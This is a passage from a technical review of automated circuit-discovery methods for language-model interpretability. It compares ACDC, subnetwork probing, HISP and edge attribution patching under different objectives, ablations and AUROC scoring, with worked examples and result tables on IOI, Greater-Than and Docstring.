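Both metrics put the five circuits in the same order because these circuits mostly fail by losing the right answer, which lowers the logit difference and raises the KL divergence. The ranking can reverse only if the circuits fail in different ways, as A and B do.

### No slope at the clean run

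Plain EAP can't use KL divergence, and the gradient with respect to the circuit's logits shows why:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial h_t}=q_t-p_t$$

where $q_t$ is the circuit's probability for token $t$. On a clean run with nothing ablated, the circuit is the whole model, so $q_t=p_t$ for every token and the gradient is zero. The backward pass multiplies this zero vector by further derivatives on its way to earlier nodes, so the gradient is zero at every node. Syed and colleagues give the same reason in another form: KL divergence has its minimum at the unablated model, and gradients vanish at a minimum.

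Consider an edge that controls the gap between the logits of two tokens, in a model with no other tokens. On the clean prompt the gap is 2, so the right token has a probability of 88.1%. With the edge ablated, the gap is 0 and both tokens have 50%. The KL divergence caused by the ablation is

$$0.881\,\log\frac{0.881}{0.5}+0.119\,\log\frac{0.119}{0.5}\approx 0.33$$

EAP multiplies the change in the signal by a gradient of zero, so its estimate is 0, as it would be for every edge, however important. If the objective is logit difference instead, the gradient with respect to the gap is 1 everywhere, and EAP's estimate of −2 is exact.

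EAP-IG gives the same edge a score above zero. If the gap moves in proportion to the blend of the two prompts, its values at the five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these points are −0.282, −0.191, −0.112, −0.049 and 0, which average −0.127. Multiplying this average by the change of −2 gives an estimate of 0.25. The true value is 0.33, and the estimate is lower because the steps leave out the corrupted end of the path, where the slope is steepest. With 50 steps the estimate would be 0.32.

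The second-order term of the Taylor expansion is also nonzero, at $\tfrac12\times 2^2\times 0.881\times 0.119\approx 0.21$, so a second-order correction like the one Zhang and Wang added to attribution patching would in principle give the edge a positive score.

A benchmark that used KL divergence for every algorithm would therefore handicap plain EAP for a reason unrelated to how well it finds circuits. EAP's scores might not be exactly zero, either. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) examines how PyTorch calculates KL divergence and its gradient. When two distributions are identical, PyTorch can still return a tiny non-zero gradient, because it subtracts two probability vectors that it has rounded separately. EAP would then rank the edges by rounding noise.

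The adapted version of HISP should have the same problem, since its formula also uses the gradient on the clean prompt. With KL divergence as the objective, the printed formula would make every score zero. Conmy and colleagues still report HISP results for KL divergence, so these results must come from either rounding or code that departs from the formula.

ACDC doesn't use gradients, so a zero gradient at the starting point does not affect it. SP and Edge Pruning use gradients, but they sample their masks randomly, which partly closes some of them from the start of training. The sparsity penalty soon closes more. The circuit's output then differs from the model's, so the gradient is no longer zero.

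Because the KL curve is flat near its minimum, it also creates a difference between algorithms that score edges separately and algorithms that remove them in sequence. For small changes in the logits, the divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose ten edges each contribute 0.1 to the logit gap of 2. Ablating any one of them alone raises the divergence by about 0.0005, but ablating all ten raises it by 0.067, more than 12 times the sum of the separate increases. Logit difference doesn't have this discrepancy, because ten losses of 0.1 add up to a loss of 1.

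An algorithm that measures each edge in an otherwise intact model would give all ten edges the same tiny KL score and might discard them all. ACDC compares each removal with the current circuit, so the KL increase per removal grows as edges are removed. With a threshold of 0.01, it would remove seven edges and keep the last three it tested, although all ten are interchangeable. If the objective were logit difference and the threshold 0.15, ACDC would remove all ten, since each removal changes the logit difference by only 0.1. Changing the objective can therefore favour either sequential search or separate scoring, even when every edge score is exact.

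### Overshooting the model

A circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. An algorithm that maximizes logit difference can therefore find circuits that match the model's behaviour less closely as its objective improves.

Conmy and colleagues saw this most clearly with SP. In early experiments on IOI, they trained the masks to produce a large logit difference and got values as high as 20 from circuits that didn't resemble the one found by hand. A difference of 20 makes the right name about 485 million times as likely as the wrong one. (The paper says more than a billion, which would require a difference of 20.7.) In ACDC runs with the same objective, the logit difference never exceeded 7. SP adjusts all its masks together, so it can search for combinations that increase the difference, while ACDC can only delete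 one edge at a time. The same objective can therefore distort one algorithm's circuits much more than another's.

ACDC's circuits still had logit differences both above and below the model's. In one run of an early version that maximized the logit difference on IOI, the value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. The paper compares this with 3.55, which it describes as the logit difference of the IOI circuit. That figure is probably the full model's, since Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for GPT-2 small. Elsewhere, the paper gives 4.11 for the model and 3.24 for the hand-found circuit, which are also within the range. Some of the largest swings occurred when the algorithm briefly removed an important edge before restoring it, so the circuits it settled on varied less.

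#### The two alternative rules

Besides maximizing the logit difference, Conmy and colleagues tried matching the full model's logit difference and keeping every edge with a large effect. Two hypothetical edges show how these three tests compare. One adds 1 to the logit difference, and the other, which belongs to a negative head, lowers it by 1. The full model's logit difference is 3.55, and the threshold is 0.1.

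| Edge tested | Logit difference before and after removal | Maximize | Match the model | Keep large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 3.0 to 2.0 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Useful | 5.0 to 4.0 | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Negative | 3.0 to 4.0 | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Negative | 5.0 to 6.0 | Remove | Keep | Keep |

Under the matching rule, the decision depends on whether the current circuit's value is above or below the full model's value of 3.55. If the circuit is at 5.0, removing the useful edge brings it closer to 3.55, so the algorithm removes the edge. If the circuit is at 3.0, the same removal moves it further away, so the algorithm keeps the edge. Earlier removals determine the circuit's value, so the result depends more on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues reported this instability as a reason for preferring KL divergence. For KL divergence, matching and minimizing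 are the same rule, because the full model's value is the minimum.

The rule that keeps edges whose removal causes a large change treats both edges consistently, and in principle it should recover negative heads. But it compares each circuit only with the previous one, so thirty removals that each raise the logit difference by 0.06 would all be allowed under a threshold of 0.067, even though together they would raise it by 1.8.

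#### The sign of the general rule

The paper's general version of the ACDC test, $F(H)-F(H_{\text{new}})<\tau$, has its terms reversed and would ruin a search if applied as printed. Suppose $F$ is KL divergence and removing an edge raises it from 0.1 to 0.6. The printed test gives $0.1-0.6=-0.5$, which is below any positive threshold, so the algorithm would delete an important edge. It would keep only edges whose removal substantially improved the match with the model.

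The printed formula would be correct for an objective where higher values are better, such as logit difference before negation. This suggests an error in the write-up, perhaps left over from a version that maximized $F$. A search with the reversed sign is very unlikely to have found circuits that resemble the ones found by hand.

#### Why negative heads disappear

GPT-2 small has two Negative Name Mover heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, that lower the logit of the correct name on IOI. The hand-found circuit includes both. Removing either one raises the logit difference, so an algorithm that maximizes it will remove them at any threshold. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC with this objective did not recover the negative heads at any threshold they tried.

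KL divergence penalizes the removal of negative heads, but only weakly. In a two-token model with a logit gap of 3.55, removing a useful head that contributes 1 to the gap gives a divergence of 0.019. Removing a negative head of the same strength gives 0.010. The model already assigns 97% probability to the right answer, so increasing the gap by 1 changes the probabilities less than decreasing it by 1. A threshold between the two divergences would keep the useful head and discard the negative one. This fits the ACDC results on IOI with the KL objective. At a threshold of 0.0575, the circuit had no negative heads. At 0.00398, it included both negative heads, but it had also grown to 443 edges and contained heads that the hand analysis had not identified.

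EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so an edge that lowers the logit difference by 1 ranks as high as one that raises it by 1. Hanna and colleagues point out that signed scores would give circuits that perform better on the task but lack important negative components. With logit difference as the objective, ACDC therefore loses the negative heads, while EAP can keep them. With KL divergence, ACDC can recover them at a low enough threshold, but plain EAP no longer works.

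The scoring rule then determines whether losing these heads counts as a fault. Suppose one algorithm's circuit recovers 120% of the model's logit difference and another's recovers 95%. The first algorithm ranks higher if a higher score is better, but the second ranks higher if the goal is to be close to 100%.

### Constant signals and replacement values

Changing the replacement value can reverse a ranking even if the objective stays the same. Suppose two edges feed the same later component, and the output measure depends on the sum of their signals. The constant edge carries 3 on every prompt. The answer edge carries +1 when one name is the right answer and −1 when the other is, so its sign flips on the corrupted prompt. Zero ablation changes the constant edge by 3 and the answer edge by 1, so it ranks the constant edge first. Mean and resample ablation both leave the constant edge at 3.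 Mean ablation changes the answer edge by 1, from ±1 to its mean of 0, and resample ablation changes it by 2, so both rank the answer edge first.

A template edge can distinguish the other two. For example, it could carry +2 on prompts in one sentence template and −2 on prompts in another, with each clean prompt using the same template as its corrupted partner.

| Edge | Signal | Zero ablation | Mean ablation over both templates | Resample ablation from the partner |
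|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant edge | 3 on every prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer edge | +1 or −1, depending on the right answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Template edge | +2 or −2, depending on the template | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each type of ablation puts a different edge first. The scores would also change with other prompts. Averaging within one template would give the template edge a score of 0, and resampling from the other template would give it 4. Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation to give results similar to their resample ablation. In this example, that is true only if the prompts in the averaging set differ in the same information as the prompt pairs do.

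A circuit may still need the constant signal as an offset for a later component, but the offset can't explain why the model chooses different names on different prompts. Resample ablation can't detect such edges or, for the same reason, a positional signal in a compiled transformer. Zero ablation detects them, along with constants unrelated to the task. Hanna and colleagues cite the argument that zeros can push activations outside their normal range and break the model even when the ablated component is unimportant.

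Switching from resample to zero ablation can make circuits score better or worse. On Docstring, ACDC with logit difference as the objective and resample ablation found a circuit with a KL divergence of 0.67 and a logit difference of 0.32. When Conmy and colleagues used zero ablation with the same threshold, the circuit had more edges, but its KL divergence was 3.35 and its logit difference was −2.9. They changed the ablation used to find the circuit and apparently also the one used to score it. On induction, where they changed both, all three algorithms generally got lower losses with zero ablation. This puzzled them because zeros should be more destructive. They suggested that zeros disrupt negative components more strongly, which would improve a circuit's score.

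The distance between the replacement value and the normal one also affects the algorithms differently. ACDC runs the model with the replacement in place, so the distance doesn't affect its accuracy. EAP extrapolates linearly from the clean signal, and its leading error grows with the square of the distance. In the example above, zero ablation moves the constant edge by 3 and resampling moves the answer edge by 2. If the objective is equally curved in both directions, the error for the constant edge is $9/4$ times as large. Switching to zero ablation can therefore harm EAP's ordering more than ACDC's, even if the two would select the same edges with perfect estimates.

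Training a mask can also exploit the replacement value. Conmy and colleagues tested this with reset networks, in which they shuffled the weights of each layer's attention heads and the bias terms of the MLPs. The shuffled model no longer performs the task, so there should be no circuit to find. With zero ablation, SP and HISP still reduced the reset network's KL divergence from the original model, and SP also did so to some extent with resample ablation. All the algorithms reached a clearly lower KL divergence on the trained model, so they do respond to the real computation. But part of an algorithm's good score under zero ablation may come from a combination of edges that happens to produce the right output.

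*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed setting an ablated component to the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss, to avoid unnecessary damage. For the constant edge, that value is 3, so ablating it has no effect. For the answer edge, it is 0, as with mean ablation, if the loss is symmetric around 0. In a model with strong nonlinearities, the best constant can differ from the average. Li and Janson used this ablation both to find circuits and to evaluate them, and reported smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods gave. Because the best constant depends on the loss, changing the objective can also change the replacement value.

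### Rounding errors in small KL scores

KL divergence is also much more vulnerable to rounding error than logit difference. When an ablation changes the output only slightly, the divergence is a tiny sum of much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so the computed value may be mostly rounding error. In the two-token model with a gap of 2, an edge that changes the gap by 0.001 gives a true KL divergence of about $5\times10^{-8}$. FP32, the standard 32-bit number format, rounds with a relative error of up to about $6\times10^{-8}$, so terms of ordinary size can produce errors as large as the divergence itself. The 0.001 change in logit difference is still easy to measure, because FP32 numbers near 10 are only about a millionth apart.

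Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters for circuit discovery. They took the ACDC loop from AutoCircuit and restored each edge after scoring it, so no score depended on earlier removals. For every edge, they compared the library's KL score with a 64-bit calculation from the same logits, so only the arithmetic of the discovery objective differed. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. The table also gives the results for FP16, a 16-bit format that saves memory.

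| Task and model | Edges scored | Wrong scores, FP32 | Negative scores, FP32 | Top 1,000 edges recovered, FP32 | Top 1,000 edges recovered, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | 19.3% | 1,449 | 100% | 96.3% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | 45.8% | 3,271 | 100% | 69.8% |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 1,272 | 2.4% | 0 | 100% | 95.9% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 29,999 (a 13% sample) | 58.8% | 4,401 | 100% | 37.5% |

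In FP32, the wrong scores belong to the least important edges. On IOI with GPT-2 small, at least 97% of the scores below $10^{-8}$ were wrong, 73% of those between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, 9% of those between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, and none above $10^{-6}$. Two edges can swap ranks only if the difference between their scores is smaller than the rounding error. An error of $10^{-7}$ can reorder scores of $2\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$, but not scores of 0.01 and 0.02. The top 1,000 edges were therefore the same in every FP32 test, although this is weak evidence for Docstring, where the model has fewer than 1,300 edges.

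The effect of FP32 rounding on a circuit depends on the threshold. In the library's scores for IOI on GPT-2 small, 84 edges fell on the wrong side of a threshold of $10^{-6}$, seven at $10^{-5}$, and none at $10^{-4}$. Conmy and colleagues used much higher IOI thresholds, 0.0575 and 0.00398, so rounding is unlikely to cause reversals among small circuits. It could matter more for runs with extremely low thresholds, or for a score like AUROC, which also depends on the order of edges near the bottom of the ranking.

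In FP16 the errors reach much higher in the ranking. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the library's scores were wrong for 341 of the 739 edges in the published circuit. Calculating the KL divergence directly from the logits with a more stable formula removed nearly all of these errors, but only relative to the FP16 model's own output. The FP16 model's activations differ slightly from the FP32 model's, and this noise alone can outweigh the effect of a weak edge. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the median edge score was about $2\times10^{-4}$ in FP16 and $9\times10^{-7}$ in FP32. Even with accurate KL values, the FP16 and FP32 edge rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63 on GPT-2 small and 0.39 on GPT-2 medium, where 1 means identical rankings.

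When Yang and colleagues ran the normal sequential version of ACDC on IOI with GPT-2 small, the better formula made no measurable difference, bringing at most 3.3% more edges into agreement with the FP32 circuit. Each decision changes the circuit used for the next, so a tiny numerical difference can alter many later decisions. Two accurate ways of calculating the divergence disagreed with each other on as many edges as either did with the library's version. Each test was run only once.

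## Recovery of circuits found by hand

Two 2023 studies were the first to compare these algorithms, measuring how well each one recovers a circuit already found by hand. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, SP and HISP on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and Syed and colleagues added EAP a few months later. Both groups scored the algorithms by AUROC against the published circuits. Conmy and colleagues did so for each combination of two discovery objectives (KL divergence and the task's own measure) and two discovery ablations (resample and zero).

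### Turning published circuits into lists of edges

A published circuit is mostly a diagram with an explanation of what each group of heads does. Computing AUROC requires a complete list of edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to settle details that the original researchers had left open.

For IOI, they started from Wang and colleagues' diagram, which groups the 26 heads into classes connected by arrows. For each arrow, they connected every head in the first class to every head in the second. They also included all connections between these heads and the MLPs. The resulting circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the 32,923 in their version of the GPT-2 small graph.

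The Greater-Than reference has 262 edges. In the hand-found circuit, every earlier layer feeds the queries of certain heads in the middle of the model, and these connections would have made up more than half of the reference. Conmy and colleagues kept only those that start at early MLPs, which they call a compromise. The Docstring reference has 37 edges. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed these edges but never tested them because they had no software for ablating single edges.

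These decisions affect the scores. On Greater-Than, finding a real connection from an early attention head to one of those queries counts as a false positive. On IOI, an algorithm gets credit for MLP edges that nobody had examined individually. Hanna and colleagues instead left MLPs out of their 2024 IOI comparison because the hand-found circuit doesn't cover them. The two papers therefore compare algorithms with different versions of the IOI circuit.

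### Edge-level results

The table gives the AUROC for classifying edges. Only the settings used to find the circuits differ between the rows for each task.

| Task | Discovery objective | Discovery ablation | ACDC | SP | HISP | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | Resample | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | ACDC |
| Docstring | Logit difference | Resample | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | ACDC |
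| Docstring | KL divergence | Zero | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 | ACDC |
| Docstring | Logit difference | Zero | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 | ACDC |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | Resample | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | ACDC |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | Resample | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | SP |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | Zero | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 | ACDC |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | Zero | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 | HISP |
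| IOI | KL divergence | Resample | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | ACDC |
| IOI | Logit difference | Resample | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | HISP |
| IOI | KL divergence | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 | HISP |
| IOI | Logit difference | Zero | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 | HISP |

In Conmy and colleagues' main setting, KL divergence with resample ablation, ACDC ranks first on all three tasks, ahead of SP by 0.045 to 0.047.

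Changing only the objective, with resample ablation held fixed, reverses the ranking on IOI, moving ACDC from first to last and HISP from last to first. Most of this comes from ACDC, whose AUROC falls by 0.280, while HISP's rises by only 0.047. On Greater-Than, ACDC's AUROC falls even further, by 0.392, and SP's barely changes. On Docstring, the objective makes almost no difference to any of the three algorithms.

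The drop on IOI is larger for ACDC than for SP, which loses 0.116. This is a little surprising, since SP was the algorithm that reached extremely large logit differences when it optimized them. Apparently, a circuit's logit difference can far exceed the model's even when the circuit contains many of the right edges.

Conmy and colleagues also scored ACDC on IOI with the alternative rule that keeps every edge with a large effect in either direction. With resample ablation, this rule's ROC curve was worse than plain logit difference's, which was worse than KL divergence's, even though the rule should protect the negative heads.

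Changing only the ablation, with KL divergence as the objective, lowers SP's AUROC the most, by 0.509 on Docstring, 0.643 on Greater-Than and 0.337 on IOI. ACDC's AUROC falls by 0.076, 0.152 and 0.330 on the same tasks. SP therefore depends heavily on the ablation on all three tasks. ACDC depends heavily on the objective on two of them.

The algorithm with the highest mean over the tasks also changes with the objective and the type of ablation. ACDC is highest with KL divergence and resample ablation (0.901), SP with the task measure and resample ablation (0.820), and HISP with zero ablation under either objective (0.763 and 0.788).

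The paper's summary is more favourable to ACDC than its tables. In the summary, Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC has a higher AUROC than both alternatives on IOI, Greater-Than and one of the two compiled models, and is therefore the best algorithm overall. The tables support this for IOI and Greater-Than in the main setting, but on that compiled model ACDC's AUROC is 0.200 and HISP's is 0.577. The summary also omits Docstring, where ACDC does best, and may describe an earlier set of runs. In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the results are mixed on whether ACDC or SP is better.

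Atkinson and Prakash (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They report an AUROC across all tasks of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for SP, and they describe ACDC's performance on Docstring as poor. Those figures don't match the final tables. In the main setting, the average over the three language-model tasks and the two compiled models is 0.717 for ACDC, 0.709 for HISP and 0.657 for SP. Atkinson and Prakash probably relied on an earlier version too, though their notes don't give enough detail to be certain. Even in the final tables, ACDC's lead of 0.008 over HISP is weak evidence that it is the best algorithm.

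### How the curve is drawn

Several AUROCs in the table are below 0.5, which normally means that a ranking is worse than random. Here they mean something different because of how Conmy and colleagues drew their curves.

HISP's single ranking gives its curve a point for every possible circuit size, while the curves for ACDC and SP have gaps between their separate runs. Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps pessimistically, assuming that the share of correct edges doesn't rise until the next circuit that was actually found. Suppose an algorithm produced a single circuit with true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$. The two ways of completing the curve give

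$$\text{pessimistic area}=t\,(1-f),\qquad \text{straight-line area}=\frac{1+t-f}{2}$$

With $t=0.8$ and $f=0.05$, the pessimistic area is 0.76 and the straight-line area is 0.875. The difference of 0.115 is more than twice ACDC's lead over SP in the main setting. For a random circuit that contains half of the correct edges and half of the wrong ones, the areas are 0.25 and 0.5. A low score such as SP's 0.163 on Greater-Than could therefore come from a random ranking and a patchy set of runs, and doesn't necessarily mean that SP prefers the wrong edges.

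The curve also leaves out any circuit for which another run found at least as many correct edges with no more wrong ones. Because of this rule and the pessimistic interpolation between points, an additional run can raise the area under the curve but never lower it. The AUROC of ACDC and SP therefore depends partly on how many settings the researchers tried, while HISP's does not.

On Greater-Than, an algorithm can find a good circuit and still have a low AUROC. Conmy and colleagues' most prominent result is an ACDC run on this task that selected 68 edges, all of them among the 262 in the hand-found circuit. The run used probability difference as the objective and a threshold of 0.01585. With this objective and resample ablation, ACDC's AUROC is 0.461, its lowest on any of the three tasks with that ablation. The 68 edges are 26% of the reference circuit, so if this were the only run, the pessimistic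 area would be 0.26 and the straight-line area 0.63. The circuit would suit a researcher who wanted a small one without false positives, but the AUROC is poor because ACDC's larger circuits added many other edges without recovering much more of the reference.

### Scoring nodes instead of edges

Because SP and HISP select components rather than edges, Conmy and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for classifying nodes, using the same discovery runs.

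| Task | Discovery objective | Discovery ablation | ACDC | SP | HISP | Highest, nodes | Highest, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | Resample | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 | ACDC | ACDC |
| Docstring | Logit difference | Resample | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 | SP | ACDC |
| Docstring | KL divergence | Zero | 0.837 | 0.420 | 0.881 | HISP | ACDC |
| Docstring | Logit difference | Zero | 0.825 | 0.398 | 0.889 | HISP | ACDC |
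| Greater-Than | KL divergence | Resample | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 | ACDC | ACDC |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | Resample | 0.766 | 0.811 | 0.631 | SP | SP |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | Zero | 0.887 | 0.134 | 0.642 | ACDC | ACDC |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | Zero | 0.783 | 0.522 | 0.631 | ACDC | HISP |
| IOI | KL divergence | Resample | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 | ACDC | ACDC |
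| IOI | Logit difference | Resample | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 | SP | HISP |
| IOI | KL divergence | Zero | 0.458 | 0.605 | 0.671 | HISP | HISP |
| IOI | Logit difference | Zero | 0.424 | 0.479 | 0.728 | HISP | HISP |

The top algorithm changes in five of the 12 rows. On Docstring, ACDC no longer comes first in every setting, only in the main one. On IOI with logit difference and resample ablation, HISP drops from first to last even though its circuits are unchanged.

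The order of ACDC and SP reverses more consistently with resample ablation. ACDC has the highest node score on every task when the objective is KL divergence, and SP has the highest on every task when the objective is the task's own measure. Some of the gaps are tiny, though. SP leads by 0.003 on Docstring, and the tables include no error bars to show whether another run would reproduce that lead.

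Node scoring doesn't reliably raise the scores of algorithms that select nodes, although it is meant to be fairer to them. HISP's score rises on Docstring and falls on the other two tasks. One possible reason for the drop on IOI is that the reference circuit connects whole classes of heads to each other and to the MLPs. An algorithm that includes every edge between its chosen nodes matches such a dense reference more easily, so the edge score may already have favoured HISP on this task.

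ACDC shows the reverse pattern on Greater-Than with probability difference. It scores 0.461 for edges and 0.766 for nodes, so it finds a good share of the right components but misses many of the connections between them.

### Did HISP run with zero ablation?

HISP's scores hardly differ between resample and zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues report 16 pairs of HISP scores, counting edge and node scores and the two compiled models, and 14 of the pairs are identical to three decimal places. The other two are for IOI with KL divergence, where the edge score is 0.789 with resample ablation and 0.792 with zero ablation, and the node score is 0.668 with resample ablation and 0.671 with zero ablation. All 32 corresponding pairs for ACDC and SP differ, mostly by a lot.

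Separate runs should have given different scores. HISP's formula does not include the corrupted activation under zero ablation, so a component with a large constant output would get a high score under zero ablation and a score of zero under resample ablation. The two versions should therefore rank the components differently, and the resulting AUROCs would be very unlikely to agree this often by chance.

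The simplest explanation is that both tables contain results from the same type of HISP run, either because the code ignored the ablation setting or because the numbers were copied. A repeated run could account for the difference of 0.003 on IOI. The paper doesn't contain enough information to confirm this or to determine which ablation the runs would have used.

HISP's first places with zero ablation are therefore doubtful. If all its runs used resample ablation, the rows for zero ablation compare HISP in one setting with ACDC and SP in another, which gives HISP a large advantage. If all its runs used zero ablation, the rows for resample ablation are doubtful instead, including HISP's first place on IOI with logit difference. In either case, the tables can't show how the type of ablation affects HISP.

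With resample ablation, changing the objective from KL divergence to the task's own measure reverses the order of ACDC and SP on Greater-Than and IOI when edges are scored, and on all three tasks when nodes are scored. Changing the ablation alone reverses their edge-level order only on IOI with logit difference, where both algorithms end up below 0.5. It also reverses their order on the nodes of the IOI circuit when the objective is KL divergence. These tables are fairly strong evidence that the objective can reverse a ranking. Changing the ablation changes the scores a lot but causes few reversals that don't involve HISP.

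### EAP against the earlier algorithms

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, SP and HISP on the hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. EAP had the highest average AUROC, but a single strong task can raise an average, so this doesn't establish that EAP is the best choice for each behaviour.

Since EAP can't use KL divergence, Syed and colleagues gave it each task's own measure, which complicates the comparison with ACDC. In Conmy and colleagues' tables, ACDC's mean edge AUROC over the same three tasks is 0.901 with KL divergence and 0.674 with the task measure, both with resample ablation. An EAP score of 0.8, for example, would clearly beat ACDC with the task measure but clearly lose to ACDC with KL divergence. A fair claim about the algorithms therefore has to specify whether they all used the same objective or each used the one that suits it best.

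Like HISP, EAP produces a complete curve from one ranking. If the researchers filled the gaps in ACDC's curve pessimistically, some of EAP's lead may come from having more points on its curve.

Syed and colleagues grouped the edges of the IOI circuit by the class of head they come from and compared their EAP scores. Edges from the Name Mover heads mostly have negative scores, since ablating them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the Negative Name Movers mostly have positive ones. Both groups rank highly when EAP takes absolute values. Edges from earlier classes, such as the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, have scores centred on zero. This suggests that EAP recovers the end of the circuit, where heads write directly to the output, more easily than the earlier steps, a difference that an overall AUROC doesn't show.

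They also tested their suggestion of running EAP before ACDC on Docstring. They scored the combination with Youden's J, the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates at any cutoff, instead of the area under the curve. According to Atkinson and Prakash, the combination performed better.

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues repeated the test for EAP and EAP-IG with a stricter score. They took the top 1 to 200 edges from each algorithm and calculated precision (the share of selected edges that are in the reference circuit) and recall (the share of the reference circuit that the algorithm selected). On Greater-Than, EAP-IG had higher precision and recall than EAP for both edges and nodes. On IOI, the edge results were similar. For nodes, EAP-IG was ahead at first but slightly behind at high recall. Only the algorithm changed, so the result doesn't depend on a mismatch of ablations.

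### What counts as an error on Docstring

Comparing circuits head by head shows how significant a disagreement with the reference can be. For Docstring, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with KL divergence, resample ablation and a threshold of 0.095, which left 34 edges, and compared the result with the eight heads that Heimersheim and Janiak had evaluated.

ACDC's circuit includes five of the eight heads in Heimersheim and Janiak's manual docstring circuit. These are 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, where the first number is the layer and the second is the position within it, both counted from zero. Of the three heads ACDC missed, 0.2 and 0.4 don't matter for the docstring prompts. The third, 1.2, plays a supporting role that Heimersheim and Janiak considered non-essential, and ACDC found it in larger circuits. ACDC also included head 1.0, which was not among the eight. Heimersheim and Janiak had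 later added this head to their own circuit because it improved performance, and ACDC's circuit was the first to show how it connects to the others.

This circuit lacks three of the eight heads in the manual list and includes one head that is not on it. Only the omission of head 1.2 is an error in the recovered circuit, and it is minor. The other two missing heads, 0.2 and 0.4, were listed by mistake, and the extra head is part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues removed 0.2 and 0.4 from their 37-edge reference for this reason, but such a correction is possible only when someone has studied the circuit closely enough to notice the problem.

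The algorithm's circuit can also be better than the reference. Conmy and colleagues scored five Docstring circuits on both output measures, and ACDC's 98-edge circuit beat both hand-found versions. The 37-edge reference ranked a wrong argument name above the correct one on average, so it doesn't perform the task under resample ablation, even though ACDC matches it well in all four settings. A high AUROC on Docstring shows that ACDC finds the edges Heimersheim and Janiak identified, but their circuit is missing something the model needs.

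The circuit found by hand is also more detailed than the graph ACDC searched. Heimersheim and Janiak treated each token position separately and found that head 1.4 does different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues' graph combines all positions into one node for each head's query, key and value, because separating them would have made the runs much slower. ACDC therefore can't distinguish the two jobs at any threshold.

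### References with their own objective and ablation

Errors like these affect all algorithms, but the way researchers found a reference circuit can favour particular settings. Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts doesn't determine a single correct circuit, because the best circuit also depends on the type of ablation, which determines what the circuit has to do. They therefore warn about scoring algorithms by overlap with published circuits. They also tested the IOI and Docstring circuits more precisely and found them much less faithful than reported.

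The researchers who found the three circuits by hand used resample ablation and a task measure, either logit difference or probability difference. If the reference favours algorithms that use the same settings, resample ablation should score better than zero ablation. For ACDC and SP, it does in 11 of the 12 comparisons between edge scores that differ only in the ablation. The exception is ACDC on Greater-Than with probability difference, where both scores are below 0.5. But resample ablation might also be a better way to find circuits, and the tables can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, someone would have to build a second reference by hand with zero ablation and see whether the order changed.

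The objective doesn't have the same effect. With resample ablation, ACDC scores better on all three tasks when it uses KL divergence than when it uses logit difference, although a reference found with logit difference should favour algorithms that optimize logit difference. On IOI, where Wang and colleagues used logit difference, the gap is 0.280. This makes it less likely that ACDC's better scores with KL divergence are an artefact of the reference. One reason may be that people don't optimize a measure as mechanically as ACDC does. For example, Wang and colleagues kept the negative heads, but ACDC with logit difference did not.

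Conmy and colleagues also ran discovery for IOI on 50 examples of a single sentence template, whereas Wang and colleagues had used several templates. Every algorithm would therefore miss an edge that matters only in the other templates. This lowers the scores but should affect all the algorithms by similar amounts.

### Overlap and faithfulness

Even if the reference were perfect, a circuit that resembles it might not behave like it. To test this, Hanna and colleagues (2024) took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit, and measured its faithfulness with resample ablation and normalized logit difference. Its faithfulness was 0%, which on IOI means that the circuit had practically no preference for the right name. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

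This is strong evidence against node overlap but weaker evidence against AUROC for edges, because a circuit can contain nearly all of the right heads without the connections that make them work. The edge-level evidence comes from subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose "are" instead of "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". Nobody had found this circuit by hand, so Hanna and colleagues built one by patching each edge individually and keeping the edges with the largest effects, then compared the EAP and EAP-IG circuits with it. At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more nodes and more edges with the patched circuit than EAP-IG's did, but EAP's circuit had poor faithfulness and the other two had good faithfulness. EAP had probably missed one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP. Without that edge the rest of the circuit receives the wrong input, but an overlap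 score counts it the same as any other.

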